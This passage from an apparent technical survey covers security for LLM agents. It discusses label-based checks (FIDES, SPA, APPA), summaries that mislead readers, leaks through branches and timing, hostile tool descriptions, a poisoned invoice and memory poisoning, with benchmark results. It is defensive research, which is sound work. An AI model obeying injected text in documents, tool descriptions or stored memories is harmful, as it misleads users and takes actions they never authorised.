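The confidential summary in that last example reaches the client without breaking a rule. Untrusted text can also do harm that no rule forbids. It can mislead the person who reads the agent's answer, influence whether an action happens, arrive with the wrong label, or stay in the agent's memory and cause harm later. Enforcing the same rules more strictly wouldn't help, so each problem needs its own remedy.

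### Summaries that mislead the reader

Suppose a building manager asks an agent to summarise three documents about an out-of-service lift. One is a letter from the repair contractor, who falsely claims to have fixed a brake fault in May. The summary repeats the claim, and the manager puts the lift back into use.

The agent only read three documents and answered its user, which no rule on actions would block. The manager took the harmful action, outside the software. A rule could check the summary's label, but the label records only that outsiders influenced the text, which is true of any summary of these documents. Narisetty and colleagues expect the problem to grow as people act on more of what agents write.

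A second model can check a summary against its sources. *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) tested such checkers on 900 answers in which people had marked every unsupported statement. One commercial system's checker, running on a 14-billion-parameter model, accepted 291 of the 302 answers that contained unsupported statements. With a simpler prompt that asked only whether the evidence supported every factual claim, the same model accepted 41 of those answers, but it also accepted only 66.9% of the sound answers, compared with 95.2% for the commercial checker.

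Neither checker would catch the contractor's lie, because the letter supports the sentence in the summary. This kind of check can detect when a model departs from its sources, perhaps because of an injection, but not when a source is false.

Text can also change after a check. An editing step might read an outside document and add a line to an answer that the checker has already approved. The system that Alpay and Alpay studied stores a digital fingerprint of the approved text and publishes only text that matches it, so the edited answer needs a new check.

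Readers could judge a summary better if they knew where it came from. In FIDES, untrusted text keeps its label even in the final answer, and Costa and colleagues suggest that an application could display the label or block the text. In one of their examples, the agent checks a hotel's rating, books a room, and replies to the user with a variable name in place of the summary of the reviews. The application then has to decide whether to replace the name with the summary.

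A bare "untrusted" mark would appear on nearly every summary of outside documents, and readers would probably learn to ignore it. Naming the source of each claim would be more useful. If the lift summary attributed the repair to the contractor's letter alone, the manager might ask for an inspection certificate. But software can guarantee the attribution only if the model reads each document in a separate call. If the model reads all three in one call, any document could influence any sentence, and an injection could make the model name the wrong source.

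### What a branch gives away

Suppose a user tells an agent to cancel Friday's squash booking if a letter from the hospital says the user needs an operation. The plan has one branch:

`if operation_needed: cancel_booking("Friday")`

The letter is private, but the cancellation contains only the word "Friday", which came from the user's request, so a check on the data in the call would allow it. Yet anyone at the squash club who knows about the instruction can infer that the user needs an operation if a cancellation arrives, and that the user doesn't need one if no cancellation arrives.

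Explicit secrecy, the property that Costa and colleagues proved for FIDES, doesn't cover this leak. *SPA*, which appeared in August 2026, does track it. In SPA, the planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and ordinary software then works out a label for each step:

label of step = label of the condition ⊔ labels of the step's inputs

Because the condition is private, the cancellation that depends on it becomes private too. SPA rejects the plan because the club may not receive private data. It does this before opening the letter, so the rejection reveals nothing about the letter's contents. Software that checked only when the cancellation was about to run would refuse only if the user needed the operation, so anyone who noticed the refusal would learn that the user needed it.

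The same rule covers loops. If an agent sends one public message for each name on a private list, the number of messages reveals the length of the list, so SPA gives every step in the loop the list's label. The rule also protects integrity. If anyone could have written the hospital letter, a forged letter could trigger the cancellation. SPA would reject the plan because its condition is untrusted.

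These checks also reject plans that the user wants. On AgentDojo, with the small model GPT-5.4 nano, SPA completed 53.0% of tasks without label checks and 29.0% with them. The checks stopped about 53% of runs before any tool ran. The tests didn't separately measure how much tracking branches reduced task completion. Most rejected plans passed untrusted results directly to tools that required trusted input, so tracking branches probably caused only part of the drop.

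Another option is to use NeuroTaint, the tool from Cai and colleagues, to look for such influence after the run. This takes one extra model call per sensitive action and comes too late to stop the action.

Outsiders can also learn from things that labels don't record. SPA stops a run if it tries to use a missing part of a value. If the plan included a later public message, the message's absence reveals that an earlier step failed. Timing and the number of requests can also leak information. Shim and colleagues cite research in which an agent's clicks and scrolling revealed facts that it never wrote down.

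A system could hide some of these clues by adding delays or always making the same number of requests, but this would slow the agent. Narisetty and colleagues note that handling such leaks thoroughly also conflicts with keeping the checking software small enough to verify. Most designs leave timing out of their guarantees.

### Wrong and missing labels

Even a perfect check gives the wrong answer if the label is wrong. Narisetty and colleagues argue that the approach depends on assigning labels correctly, and that every system they surveyed leaves this step under-specified.

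Pasted text is one example. A user copies a supplier's email into a request and asks the agent to deal with it. The software treats the user's messages as trusted, so an injection in the email reaches the planner as if the user had written it, and the later integrity checks pass. The interface could label pasted text separately, since FIDES allows a less trusted label on a user's message. But people often paste text because they want the agent to act on it, and the stricter label would then block the action.

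Labels can also be missing. Suppose a connector, the software that links an agent to an outside service, returns public comments from a bug tracker without a label. Microsoft's released version of FIDES would treat them as trusted. APPA, the system from Kravchenko and colleagues, records their status as unknown but still lets the agent read and process them. When an action requires trusted data, APPA looks for an approved procedure that can determine the label. If it finds none, it refuses the action, which is inconvenient but prevents a breach. A faulty procedure could still label the comments as trusted, although APPA limits how much trust each procedure may assign.

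Many agents reach their tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. Hungerford, Morrow and Chang (2026) explain in *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* that a tool's server can describe the tool's behaviour, such as whether it only reads data or can also destroy data. In March 2026, descriptions of trust and sensitivity were still proposals or drafts, which GitHub and OpenAI were working on because of gaps they had found in real use. But if the server supplies these descriptions, a hostile server can label its own output as trusted.

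Someone also has to decide how much text each label covers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that a web agent could label text by the site it came from. That works for a company's own site but not for a forum, where one page can contain text from hundreds of people. SA-CUA therefore labels each region of a screen separately.

A system can label data correctly but too late to stop a leak. In Kravchenko and colleagues' tests, one tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. If the agent has read nothing confidential so far, a check on its current label would allow the call. APPA blocks the email because it adds the label that the tool is expected to produce before it checks the recipient. This works only if the company has described the tool correctly.

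### Hostile tool descriptions

The planner reads the names and descriptions of its tools before it reads any data, and Costa and colleagues assume that those names and descriptions are trustworthy. Suppose an attacker offers a currency converter and writes in its description that agents should use it before every payment. The planner may add the converter to an otherwise sensible plan, and the converter can then return a false amount. Labels would stop the payment only if the company had marked the converter's output as untrusted.

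*SPA* has an optional mode that hides the real descriptions from the planner:

1. A model reads the user's request and invents descriptions of the tools the task needs.
2. The planner writes its plan using these imaginary tools.
3. A model matches each imaginary tool to an installed one and writes code to convert the inputs and outputs.
4. SPA stops if any tool has no match.

A hostile description can't add steps to this plan, but it could still influence which installed tool SPA chooses, because the model in step 3 reads the real descriptions. The mode also made SPA much less useful. Matching failed in about 75% of runs, and SPA completed only 14.1% of AgentDojo tasks even without label checks. For now, a company would probably do better to review each description when it installs a tool and whenever the description changes.

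### Text that waits in memory

An agent with persistent memory can store an attacker's text and use it a week later. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) added false statements to a memory benchmark, and a filter that screened new memories rejected none of 360 false ones. This is unsurprising because a false statement need not look like an attack.

The paper also tested a defence that ranked memories partly by how trustworthy their source was, but it made no measurable difference to the attack. In one test the ranking excluded every memory needed to answer 120 questions, and accuracy fell to about 4%. The paper concludes that no setting of the ranking was usable.

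*MemoryDojo* (2026) distinguishes two ways false information lasts. In persistence, the original entry stays in memory and the agent retrieves it again. In propagation, the agent copies the false content into new entries. An agent that retrieves a false delivery address on Tuesday may copy it into Wednesday's notes, so deleting the original entry would leave the copy in place.

When an agent summarises its notes, it can also drop the wording that marks a claim as unverified. "The supplier says its bank details have changed" may become "The supplier's bank details have changed." *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) addresses this by keeping the source in metadata that the platform controls. Software checks the metadata before the agent acts, so the check doesn't depend on how the summary is worded.

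*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) tests a defence that similarly labels each memory with its origin when the agent saves it. Across eight models and four published kinds of memory attack, none of 1,152 attempts succeeded against the defended agent, compared with 38.2% against the undefended one. The defended and undefended agents each completed 264 of 384 ordinary tasks. In a separate test, attacks on the undefended agent still succeeded 51% to 61% of the time after up to eight intervening sessions, while none succeeded against the defended agent.

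Recording where a memory came from can therefore stop it from triggering a harmful action, however long it has been stored. But a false memory can still mislead a person who reads the agent's answer, as the contractor's letter did.

### How SPA remembers an invoice

*SPA* illustrates delayed attacks with an invoice from a company called Acme. On Monday, a user asks the agent to fetch the invoice and keep its details. An attacker has put a false account number and an injected instruction in it. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed the day before. SPA handles the two requests as follows:

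1. On Monday, the planner writes a plan to fetch the invoice and have a quarantined model extract the details. It also describes what each result will contain, before any result exists.
2. SPA runs the plan and stores each result with its label and the planner's description.
3. On Tuesday, the planner sees the description and the format of the stored details, but not the details themselves. It writes a plan that retrieves them and passes them to the payment tool.
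4. The checking software restores Monday's label and joins it with the label of Tuesday's request, and of any branch or loop that contains the retrieval. The details are untrusted and the payment tool requires trusted input, so SPA rejects the plan.

The injected instruction never reaches either planner, and the false account number never reaches the payment tool.

A stored label also reflects the conditions under which a result was produced. Suppose Monday's plan had fetched a second, trustworthy document only if an untrusted email said it was needed. The document would then be stored with an untrusted label, because the email determined whether the agent fetched it.

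SPA would reject Tuesday's payment even if the invoice were genuine, because it has no way to endorse a value after checking it. The paper suggests adding one as future work. A confirmation screen like PerMIT's could let the user approve the exact account number.

AgentDojo resets the agent after every task, so it can't test memory. The researchers therefore built AgentDojo-MQ, which splits each of the 97 tasks into two to five requests that depend on earlier results. Attackers' text is present from the first request. These are the results with real tool descriptions:

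| Version of SPA | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Planner sees stored values, no label checks | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| Planner sees only descriptions, no label checks | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Planner sees only descriptions, with label checks | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Hiding the stored values hurt performance only slightly. When a later request needed a result that an earlier one had stored, its plan retrieved that result 95.4% of the time without label checks and 89.9% with them. The label checks caused most of the drop in completed tasks.

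The attack figures are much less informative because attacks rarely succeeded even when the planner could read the stored values. The paper acknowledges that the attack it used barely tests delayed poisoning. The 0.2% is about two runs, and AgentDojo counted two runs as successful attacks even though SPA had rejected their plans. The argument for SPA's memory therefore depends more on its design than on these results.

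Lasting labels also accumulate. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of agents, without using a language model, that shared tasks of 4 to 20 tool calls. An agent that received sensitive data, even just to pass it on, kept the sensitive label permanently. The researchers measured the share of tool calls that introduced sensitive data or ran under a sensitive label.

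Direct connections between agents limited the spread because the data passed through fewer intermediaries. With five agents and 4 sensitive calls out of 20, routing everything through a central coordinator raised the share of affected calls by about 5 percentage points compared with direct connections. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped, as did using more agents, although adding agents in some arrangements made the number of connections to monitor grow with the square of the number of agents.

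The labels spread under every arrangement, even when each agent could contact exactly the agents it needed. Gregory and colleagues conclude that these systems also need ways to relax labels. Relaxing an integrity label is called endorsement, and it is safe only if the attacker can't influence the check that permits it.

### Ordinary mistakes

Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel a meeting with Sam, but the calendar has meetings with two Sams, and the agent cancels the wrong one. The request and the calendar are both trustworthy, every label is correct, and the user has allowed the agent to cancel meetings. Microsoft warns that anything an agent can do at a user's request can also happen through a model's mistake or an injection.

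Kravchenko and colleagues designed APPA to treat the model's requests as untrusted, whether they come from an injection or from poor reasoning. If a model confuses two clients and tries to send one client's confidential file to the other, the label check can block the transfer. But cancelling the wrong meeting uses the same tool and labels as cancelling the right one, so these rules can't block one without blocking the other.

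SPA could make this kind of mistake harder to avoid. Its planner has no access to the calendar, so it can't detect that there are two Sams and prompt the user to choose one. SPA writes the whole plan in advance, so a user could read it before it runs, but the plan might list only finding Sam's meeting and canceling it.

A confirmation prompt just before the cancellation would be more useful if it gave Sam's full name and the meeting time. Since people often approve such prompts without reading them closely, making actions reversible also helps. For example, the agent could move files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them.
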